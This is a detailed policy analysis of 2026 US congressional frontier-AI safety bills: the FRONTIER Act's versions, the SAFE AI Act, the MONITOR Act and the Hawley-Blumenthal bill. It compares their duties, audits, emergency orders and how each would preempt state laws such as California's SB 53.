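Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote two versions of an AI safety bill in the summer of 2026, and in November Trahan outlined a third without Obernolte. All three would put federal duties on the largest AI developers, but they differ most in how they treat state law. The June draft would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill would indefinitely bar certain state rules on three subjects, and Trahan's revision would leave in place any state law stricter than the federal one. Rival bills go further on safety and would let the government test or approve models before release.

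### The June draft

The Great American AI Act of June 4 drew heavily on state laws. Its main duties fell on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold that California, New York and Illinois use (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations (IVOs).

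The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their power to regulate anything that happens once a company deploys a model. The preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress extended it.

Readers disagreed about whether the draft would preempt the existing frontier safety laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would not override them. The draft's wording better supports DLA Piper's reading, at least for part of each law. California's SB 53 requires a company to explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased weights, and much of that work happens during development. California could have argued that a duty to publish a document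 regulates disclosure rather than development.

SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, which looks more like a rule about deployment. A court might therefore have let California keep the report requirement but not the requirement for the framework behind it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned on June 16 that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court.

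### What the July bill would require

The sponsors reworked the draft for seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases, the new version narrows preemption and sharpens the rules on audits and reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had judged the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. The release quotes him calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

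The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending as part of a company's own.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
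| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years | Hire a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

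The bill's spending test would classify some companies in the state laws' lowest tier as large developers. A startup that earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years would qualify, even though its revenue is far below the states' threshold. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier under the bill and all three state laws, so none of them would require it to write a safety framework.

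A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This is a serious flaw because the bill tells the official to consider advances in efficiency, which let companies reach the same abilities with less computing and so would usually justify a lower threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

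The **safety framework** resembles the one the states require, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. None of the three state laws has an equivalent, and strict minimums could stop companies from writing frameworks too vague to violate.

The **annual audit** is similar to Illinois's. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, but does not judge whether the framework is good enough.

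### What an IVO would judge

An IVO would make that judgment for the very large developers. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. It would then assess whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as precautions good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

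That definition could permit very large risks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths, and the assessor values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or $10 billion. If the model's anticipated benefits were $20 billion, it would pass. The IVO would also have to estimate those benefits, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

The IVO would send a report of its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether it considered the response adequate. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, it would have to issue a supplemental report within a week.

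A developer could be fined for not hiring an IVO, denying it access or failing to answer its reports. The bill sets no clear penalty for a developer that replies that the recommendations are wrong and ignores them, although the Under Secretary's regulations might. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) makes a similar point about Trahan's revised version, which it says has no binding federal safety standards. A developer that rejected an IVO's advice would mainly risk bad publicity and, in the worst cases, an emergency order.

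The main check on a careless IVO would be the threat of losing its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Lawsuits would be a weaker check, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

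### Incident reports, penalties and state attorneys general

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York and Illinois, but the federal definition is wider. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which the three state laws might not have required. Members of the public could also send reports to the Under Secretary.

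The maximum federal penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. California's SB 53 has the same maximum per violation but does not state that each day counts separately. The federal penalty would also apply to small frontier developers, which the main penalty clauses in the state laws do not cover.

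State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and IVO assessments, and could enforce the federal rules by suing developers for penalties or a court order. They would normally have to notify the federal government before suing. If the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop while the federal case continued. An administration could therefore protect a company by suing it first and settling for a small penalty.

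Unlike the June draft, the July bill has no whistleblower section. This omission weakens the reporting rules because a federal regulator would learn of an unreported incident only if the developer, an auditor or an outsider disclosed it.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

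A final order would require a written finding that set out the facts. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, for example, the developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that day, the Secretary must decide by April 10, and the order lapses on April 15 unless a final order has replaced it. A final order issued on April 15 lasts until July 14. If the developer asks sooner and gets an early decision, the provisional order lapses seven days after that decision.

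Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

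The bill would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, it might have argued that it was using export controls to address such a risk. The bill would have prohibited that, though Commerce might still have tried to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign users.

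### The July preemption clause

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, assessment by outsiders, or incident reporting. This ban is much narrower than the June draft's, which covered laws about AI development in general.

But the July ban has no expiry date, so states that lost these powers in 2027 would not get them back in 2030 unless Congress repealed the ban. Some later press coverage, including Keith's account of the December panel, still describes a three-year limit, but that limit comes from the June draft.

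The ban also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum for computing or revenue. This may make little difference in the parts on disclosure and audits, because they concern only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models.

The part on incident reporting has no such limit and covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If a state required the maker of a small medical chatbot to report dangerous advice the chatbot gave to adults, Section 9 could override that rule even though the maker would have no federal duty to report anything. A court might avoid this result by relying on the heading, which refers to "frontier AI", but the sponsors could prevent the dispute by adding "frontier" to the text.

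The word "new" is harder to interpret. If it means "later than this act", the laws of California, New York and Illinois would survive and only future rules would be barred. But then the ban on *enforcing* state laws would have little purpose, since states could not adopt new ones anyway. This reading also contradicts Rep. Trahan's office, which named the three laws as the clause's targets.

"New" might instead mean "additional to the federal duties". A state could then keep a reporting rule that matched the federal one, but could not shorten the deadline. Or it might mean any duty a state creates, even one that federal law also imposes, which would leave states no rules of their own in the three areas. "Additional to the federal duties" fits the text best because it gives both "new" and "enforce" some effect. A court would still have to compare each state duty with its federal counterpart.

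The meaning of "substantive" could also be disputed. A state that required developers to send it copies of their federal incident reports could argue that this is a filing procedure that adds no real obligation. Developers could reply that a duty to report to another government is substantive. The dispute would seldom matter, because the state's attorney general could get the reports by opting in to the federal system.

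The savings clause protects four kinds of state rule: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people and companies that use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for the state's own purchase or use of AI. States could use the exception for purchases to get around the ban. For example, California could refuse to buy models from a developer that had not had an outside audit before release. Developers that wanted the state's business would need the audit, but the state could not require it of others.

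### Trahan's November revision

On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary, but not the full text, of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces this clause with "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors with little human involvement, and submit it to audits. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte had still not formally joined the new bill by December 4.

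The phrase "more protective" would remove most of the doubt about "new", but it creates other problems, including uncertainty about state rules that are exactly as strict as the federal one. Lau and colleagues describe the revision as preempting only less stringent laws, which would let an identical state rule survive. But if the text spared only more protective laws, an identical rule could be preempted, and the state could then punish a violation only through the federal law.

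Courts would also need to know whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the July bill, and it counts fewer events as incidents. But it protects whistleblowers, which the July bill does not. If courts compared provisions one by one, California would lose its incident rule and keep its whistleblower rules. If they compared whole laws, they would have to decide whether whistleblower protection makes up for slower reporting.

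A single provision can be stronger in one way and weaker in another. If a state required reports within 24 hours, but only when somebody had died, its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but the rule would miss most thefts of model weights. Another state might require companies to publish detailed results of tests for biological weapons risks. The state would call this more protective because outsiders could check the results, while a developer could answer that publication would help attackers and make the public less safe.

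Congress could reduce these disputes by requiring courts to compare rules provision by provision and to uphold a state rule unless complying with it would violate federal law. It could also let the Under Secretary decide which state laws qualify. This would be faster and more consistent than separate lawsuits, but it would give the administration, which has opposed state AI laws, the power to rule on them.

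### How four state rules would fare

| State rule | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Framework at risk for three years; release-day report probably survives | Framework, model reports and incident reports at risk with no end date; whistleblower rules probably survive | Stricter parts survive; weaker parts fall |
| New duty to pass an audit before release | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Survives |
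| Chatbot rule protecting minors | Survives if it governs products after deployment | Survives | Should survive |
| General negligence suit | Should survive | Should survive | Should survive |

**SB 53.** The whistleblower rules have a good chance of surviving the July bill because none of its three areas covers how a company treats its employees. The framework and the reports clearly fall within those areas. California might be able to keep and separately enforce the parts that match federal duties, but only if a judge reads "new" to mean "additional". Under the November revision, California could also bring its weaker incident-reporting rule up to the federal standard by cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and adopting the federal definition of an incident.

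If Illinois went beyond its annual audit and barred large developers from releasing a model until an outside auditor had approved it, the July text would block the rule, because it bars states from requiring certification or "other approval" before release. Under the June draft, Illinois could have argued that it was regulating deployment, which states could still do, but that argument would probably have failed because the audit would examine how the company had built and tested the model. Under the November version, the rule would survive because it is stricter than the federal audit, which is annual and which a developer does not have to pass before releasing a model.

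Suppose a state forbids chatbots to have sexual conversations with children. The June draft would have allowed this rule because it concerns a deployed product, but the draft would have blocked a rule ordering developers to remove certain material from their training data, because that regulates development. The July bill would allow both rules as long as they deal specifically with protecting minors from harms that arise when people use AI.

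A state bill that covers both children's safety and catastrophic risk could survive in part. According to Broadband Breakfast, Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed, included child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. It also included general safety plans and a 15-day deadline for incident reports. Section 9 would probably leave the child protection plans in force and block at least the general safety plans and the incident reports. Under the November version, the general safety plans might survive if they were stricter than the federal frameworks, but the federal 72-hour deadline would replace the 15-day one.

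Suppose thieves steal a model and use it to shut down dozens of hospitals, and 60 patients die. Their families sue the developer under ordinary state negligence law, arguing that it guarded the model's weights carelessly. The developer could cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also barred negligence claims. Section 9 also uses the word "requirements," but it expressly exempts generally applicable ones, so the families should win that argument.

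The developer's better defense would be implied preemption. It could argue, as in the airbag case, that Congress had deliberately let companies choose how to protect their weights and that a jury should not take that choice away. The families could respond that the bill requires companies to describe their security but does not approve any particular method. The families would probably win, but a savings clause alone would not guarantee it. They would be much less likely to win against the developer's IVO, because the bill's immunity provision overrides state law separately from Section 9.

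### Bills that would go further

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act the same day Trahan released her revision. Maloy is a Utah Republican, so the bill has bipartisan support, which Trahan's revision does not yet have. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

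The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, but it would give the government a much larger role than the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim and colleagues explain that federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release. CAISI could also require human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, which could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research.

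The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In some cases, this could let victims sue without showing that the developer had been careless, which a negligence suit would require. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but its emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would have IVOs do much of the testing. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. A developer could therefore have to satisfy both an Illinois audit rule and a federal licensing requirement before releasing a model.

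The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an older proposal from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would also require testing before release. It would create a partly classified testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying covered models unless they met the program's obligations. ObjectSecurity puts the minimum penalty at $1 million a day, which is the FRONTIER Act's maximum for most violations.

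The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would leave the choice of permanent rules until later. Its text on Congress.wiki calls for a plan, based on the test results, that would recommend standards, certification and possibly licensing. The tests would give Congress better evidence than it has now, but the bill would require only taking part in them, not passing them.

Federal testing would not by itself override any of the four state rules. A developer could submit a model to the Department of Energy, publish a framework for California and pass an Illinois audit without breaking any law. A developer might argue that a state audit interfered with the federal program, especially if the state demanded classified results, but it would have to prove a specific conflict.

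## Should a federal law replace state rules, add to them or leave them alone?

The Trump administration, the technology trade group CCIA and Representative Jay Obernolte want one national rule for AI developers. The privacy group EPIC wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, as does Representative Lori Trahan in her November revision of the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the AFL-CIO and many state legislators oppose preempting state laws. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) would accept narrow preemption in exchange for substantial federal duties. So far, differences among state laws have probably cost frontier developers little. But a state cannot do some of the work alone, such as testing models against classified information.

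### The case for one national rule

President Trump said in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In its March 2026 framework, the White House justified a single standard by saying that state laws should not cover "areas better suited to the Federal Government" (Lennett, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan made the argument more fully in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), published when they released their June draft. Companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50, so a failure in California can hurt people in Ohio, whose legislature has passed no frontier safety law. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote. This is a good reason for Congress to impose national duties, but it doesn't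 explain why Congress should also forbid California to impose more. People in Ohio gain nothing when California loses its law, and they already benefit from part of it, since anyone can read the safety frameworks it makes companies publish.

Supporters of a single federal rule also argue that if developers follow the strictest state's law everywhere, that state's legislators in effect govern people who cannot vote for them. A House hearing in September 2025 was titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). However, Congress represents everyone and can replace California's standard whenever it agrees on another, so California's influence is large mainly because Congress has not acted.

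The third argument is competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, told MeriTalk that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws." *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025), written by eight state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had already answered this claim. It points out that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has kept catching up anyway. It also predicts that neither country will win a lasting lead, which is speculation. It argues more convincingly that a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to write a safety framework.

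Some supporters of preemption want only a pause in state lawmaking. In January 2026 a coalition of conservative groups asked Congress for a law that "temporarily preempts" certain state AI rules while lawmakers develop a lasting framework (Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026)). But a pause reduces the pressure to finish the framework, because companies that already have relief from state laws have less reason to help pass federal ones.

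### The case for a federal floor

Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest protections that states have enacted. Keith reports that, at the December panel on preemption, Butler said a strong enough federal law could serve as a common standard and that courts would resolve any direct conflicts with state law. If Congress matched those protections, few states would have much reason to go further, and companies would get most of the uniformity they want without a ban on state laws.

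States could also correct Congress's mistakes. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) argues that states have led on privacy, online safety and AI because they can try policies while Washington is deadlocked. A federal law that set only minimum standards would let them continue. If models developed a dangerous ability that a 2027 federal law did not anticipate, a state could respond in its next legislative session.

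Industry objects that a federal floor could leave companies worse off than they are now by adding federal duties without removing state ones. In the worst case, they would face 51 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the panel that his objective was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." A floor would meet that standard if most states left it alone, but nobody can promise companies that twenty states won't exceed it in twenty different ways.

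Trahan has moved toward the floor during the year. In June she told Hendrix that she would preempt state laws "only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard", and that preemption without a meaningful standard was just a moratorium. She defended the draft's three-year sunset as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. She wanted to avoid repeating Section 230, the website liability law, which Congress never had to re-evaluate. A floor addresses the same worry by letting states act even if Congress never returns to the subject.

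### The case against any preemption

In response to the June draft, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, welcomed serious regulation of AI but told MeriTalk that "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also responding to the draft, called state lawmakers a "backstop" and said they had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.

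State officials of both parties oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. The 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress in June included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The previous November, 36 attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws (National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures called for "partnership, not preemption". Both these officials and the members of Congress who favor preemption have an interest in keeping their own power.

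ARI opposes preemption but supports federal rules, and in August it published its own plan for them. The plan would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, have independent bodies check compliance, and let the government see how companies use unreleased models and automate AI research (Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*). This position is very close to a federal floor, which overrides only weaker state rules. A company that obeys a stricter federal rule will usually satisfy a weaker state one anyway, so the main practical difference is that a floor can spare companies from filing the same report twice.

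The most concrete objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is to timing. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson says the July bill would block state laws immediately, but the market of independent verifiers it depends on would take years to set up. Suppose Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and the first verifiers got their licenses in July 2029. Illinois's mandatory audits, due to begin in January 2028, might never start, and for two years no outsider would have to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. The bill's simpler compliance audits might fill part of the gap sooner. Congress could avoid most of the problem by delaying each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty took effect.

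Refusing any trade may mean that Congress passes nothing. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, warns that the executive branch would then keep handling dangerous models case by case, using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. State laws would remain in force, but none provides an emergency procedure with hearings and deadlines.

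### The case for a narrow trade

Bullock says AI could create extreme national security risks within ten years, and perhaps within two. If it does, he argues, the government may need to regulate developers heavily, and only the federal government has enough staff, money and legal authority to do so. He thinks Congress should start now, even with modest rules, because an agency cannot build the expertise it would need in a few months.

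In exchange, he proposes what he calls one-to-one preemption. Congress would replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports about catastrophic risk with strong federal rules on the same subjects, and leave everything else to the states. He objected to the June draft because it would have overridden much more state law. In his reading, it would almost certainly have blocked a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have blocked child-safety rules for chatbots, because companies can meet some of those rules only by changing how they train a model.

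The sponsors moved toward this position in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the new clause matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the June draft's preemption, endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, also praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". So some critics had objected to the terms on which federal rules would replace state rules, rather than to the idea of replacing them.

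ARI still objected, partly because the July clause has no end date. This is a serious problem for a narrow trade because the three subjects Congress would take over are the ones on which states have written frontier safety rules. If models became more dangerous and Congress did nothing, the states would have lost the powers they most needed. Bullock similarly warned about the June draft that a good but inadequate framework from 2026 could stay in place indefinitely. An end date would help, as would a clause returning power to the states if the federal agency stopped enforcing the law.

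Before either bill existed, LawAI argued during the fight over the 2025 defense bill that any new moratorium would realistically have to come with substantive federal policy, which gave people who wanted such policy something to bargain with. Their bargaining position has since changed because Democrats, many of whom resist overriding state laws, will control both houses from January. A safety bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

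### What the companies have asked for

The four best-known American developers all say they prefer national rules, but they have treated state laws differently.

**Anthropic** opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard. The company backed the California and Illinois safety laws. Its draft federal bill of October 2026 pairs federal safety duties with preemption of state laws on the same subjects, which is close to LawAI's trade.

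OpenAI was one of several companies lobbying Washington in 2025 for national rules that would limit state laws, according to a Politico report that Gonzalez and colleagues quote. Its support for Illinois's law in 2026 is compatible with that, because a company that wants uniform rules can get them from Congress or from states that copy one another.

**Google** and **Meta** were also on Politico's list. In March 2025, Google told the White House that it favored federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Meta went further and lobbied for the moratorium. CCIA represents both companies, along with Amazon and Apple (CFO Dive). CCIA's opposition to state laws extends beyond frontier safety. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast).

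Congress cannot tell from any of this how strict a national rule each company would accept. A company can sincerely want a single national standard and still lobby to weaken it once the states can no longer act.

### Do differing state laws cost a lot?

The best-known figure comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener. He estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion from higher tax revenue.

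For the contract figure, Wagener assumes that the government will spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He uses a CCIA survey's figure of a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumes, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3% gain, or $39 billion.

The tax figure has a much bigger flaw. Wagener starts with a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He multiplies each year's gain by 17.3%, federal revenue's usual share of GDP, and adds up the results. But he credits the whole gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP without it.

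Wagener's own assumption about contracts implies a smaller gain. If preemption raised AI adoption by 20% across the economy, and the benefits rose in proportion, it would account for one-sixth of the total gain (20 of every 120 units of adoption). The extra tax revenue would fall from $561 billion to about $94 billion. If preemption were responsible for only 5% of AI's gains, the figure would be $28 billion. Wagener has also published another estimate, of up to $269 billion. None of these estimates deserves much confidence, because there is so little evidence for the main assumption.

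#### Counting bills

Wagener also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The figures come from National Conference of State Legislatures data updated on July 10 of that year, before any governor had signed a frontier safety law. None of the 131 is among the laws that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors named as its targets. Texas enacted twelve of the 131, Utah and North Dakota ten each, and California three, though California's governor signs most bills in the fall.

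Other counts differ because researchers define "AI law" differently. The Consumer Federation of America, using a Vanderbilt University database, counted 219 AI laws signed in 2025. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 of that year's new laws placed broad mandates on private companies. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) covers 276 laws from 2023 through 2025, of which 82 dealt with deepfakes and 43 were budget measures, such as money for AI courses at public universities. Only 33, from 12 states, regulated developers or the businesses that use AI. Hayden wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes broad preemption, but the categories are easy to check.

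A small number of laws can still be expensive. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a California privacy rule on automated decisions that was projected to cost businesses over half a billion dollars, and a survey in which 65% of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting AI laws. Schruers told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do it. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* describes similar problems with inconsistent definitions in chatbot laws. These are the best examples of a costly patchwork, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave most of these laws in place because it covers only catastrophic risk and incident reporting.

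#### The cost for frontier developers

The three frontier safety laws, by contrast, use nearly the same definitions, and they exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. A startup worried about conflicting state laws would rarely have to comply with them.

Few independent estimates of what these laws cost exist, so the figures here are rough. A developer that employed 20 people full time on compliance, at $400,000 each including benefits, would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for the smallest company in the top tier and 0.08% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Most of the money would go to writing the framework, assessing risks and preparing for audits.

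Preemption would save little of that cost if Congress imposed the same duties. Companies would save only what they spend on differences between state rules, such as sending one incident report to several offices or registering in two states. They would save much more if Congress imposed weaker duties, but that saving would come from less regulation rather than uniformity. CCIA's estimate does not separate the two savings.

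Costs could grow if more states pass laws that don't copy existing ones. Fiefia's bill in Utah already differed from the Illinois model by including a child protection plan and a 15-day reporting deadline. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)). He meant that each new and different state law makes it harder for Congress to override them all. That is a reason for Congress to decide soon, but it does not show that the present laws are costly.

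### Can states do the job?

#### Staff and rulemaking

Bullock worries mainly that the states lack expertise. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but the AI field has no such standards yet, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write them. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. Bullock thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex program for technology companies based elsewhere. New York's law allows regulations, but a department that supervises banks and insurers would write them.

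California's experience supports part of this argument. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", which is far less detailed than its competitors' frameworks, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand more detail. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could require it.

However, the federal advantage is partly hypothetical, because CAISI still has no power to make rules and Congress has not settled its funding. Bullock also points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A state with a few motivated specialists may do better than a federal agency whose leaders don't want to enforce the law. California could hire such specialists more easily than most states, since many already live there.

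#### Classified information

Hiring more experts would not give states the classified information that some tests of AI models require. Checking whether a model gives accurate help with a nuclear weapon means comparing its answers with secret designs, which federal law restricts to a small group of people with security clearances. The National Security Agency's test of models' cyberattack abilities is also classified. Governors and some state officials can receive classified briefings, but federal agencies decide what to share.

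This limits what a state can test more than what it can require. California can make a company publish its safety plan or report an accident without knowing any secrets. A sensible division would leave weapons testing to the federal government. That would not require preemption, because a federal testing program and a state disclosure rule can coexist.

#### Reach

A state can regulate out-of-state companies that do business within its borders, as California did with pork producers. All the large developers want customers in California and New York, so they can't realistically avoid those states' laws by leaving.

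States have less power over a product before it reaches customers. If a company trains a model in another state and uses it only in its own offices there, Illinois has a weak claim to regulate it, even though the model could escape and hurt people in Illinois. States also have no control over exports and little leverage over a foreign company that posts a model's weights online. The federal government could regulate the domestic company directly and would at least have trade and diplomatic tools to use with the foreign one.

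#### One state setting the rule for all

Because developers sell the same model everywhere, one large state can change what they do nationally. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois are more likely to create a "de-facto national standard" than a 50-state patchwork. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for state and federal safety laws, but the record so far supports his claim, since companies can publish one framework for all three states.

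Using three states' laws as a national standard works better for some duties than for others. Anyone can read a document that a company publishes for California, but a confidential incident report to California does not help officials in Texas unless California shares it. The standard also depends on the three legislatures continuing to agree, and any of them could change its law next year.

### Three precedents

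Congress has used a ceiling, a floor and a special exception before, in laws on spam, medical privacy and car emissions.

| Federal law | What happened to stricter state rules | Who judges whether a state rule survives |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | Overridden, except rules against false or deceptive email | Courts |
| HIPAA privacy rule, 2000 | Preserved | Mostly companies' lawyers, then courts |
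| Clean Air Act car standards, 1967 | Overridden, except California's if it gets a waiver | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |

The CAN-SPAM Act is the closest match to the current dispute. In September 2003 California banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to receive it. That December Congress passed the weaker CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's ban was due to start. The Act lets a company send marketing email to anyone until that person opts out. It also overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, so California's ban never took effect. The Act did simplify the rules for businesses, because more than 30 states had already passed spam laws.

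Congress has never replaced the opt-out rule, though the internet has changed greatly since 2003. States kept the power to ban deceptive email, but lawyers disputed the extent of that power. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the act preempted claims brought under Washington State's law over minor flaws in email headers. A federal ceiling on AI rules could likewise last for decades without an update, and courts would decide how much state power an exception preserves.

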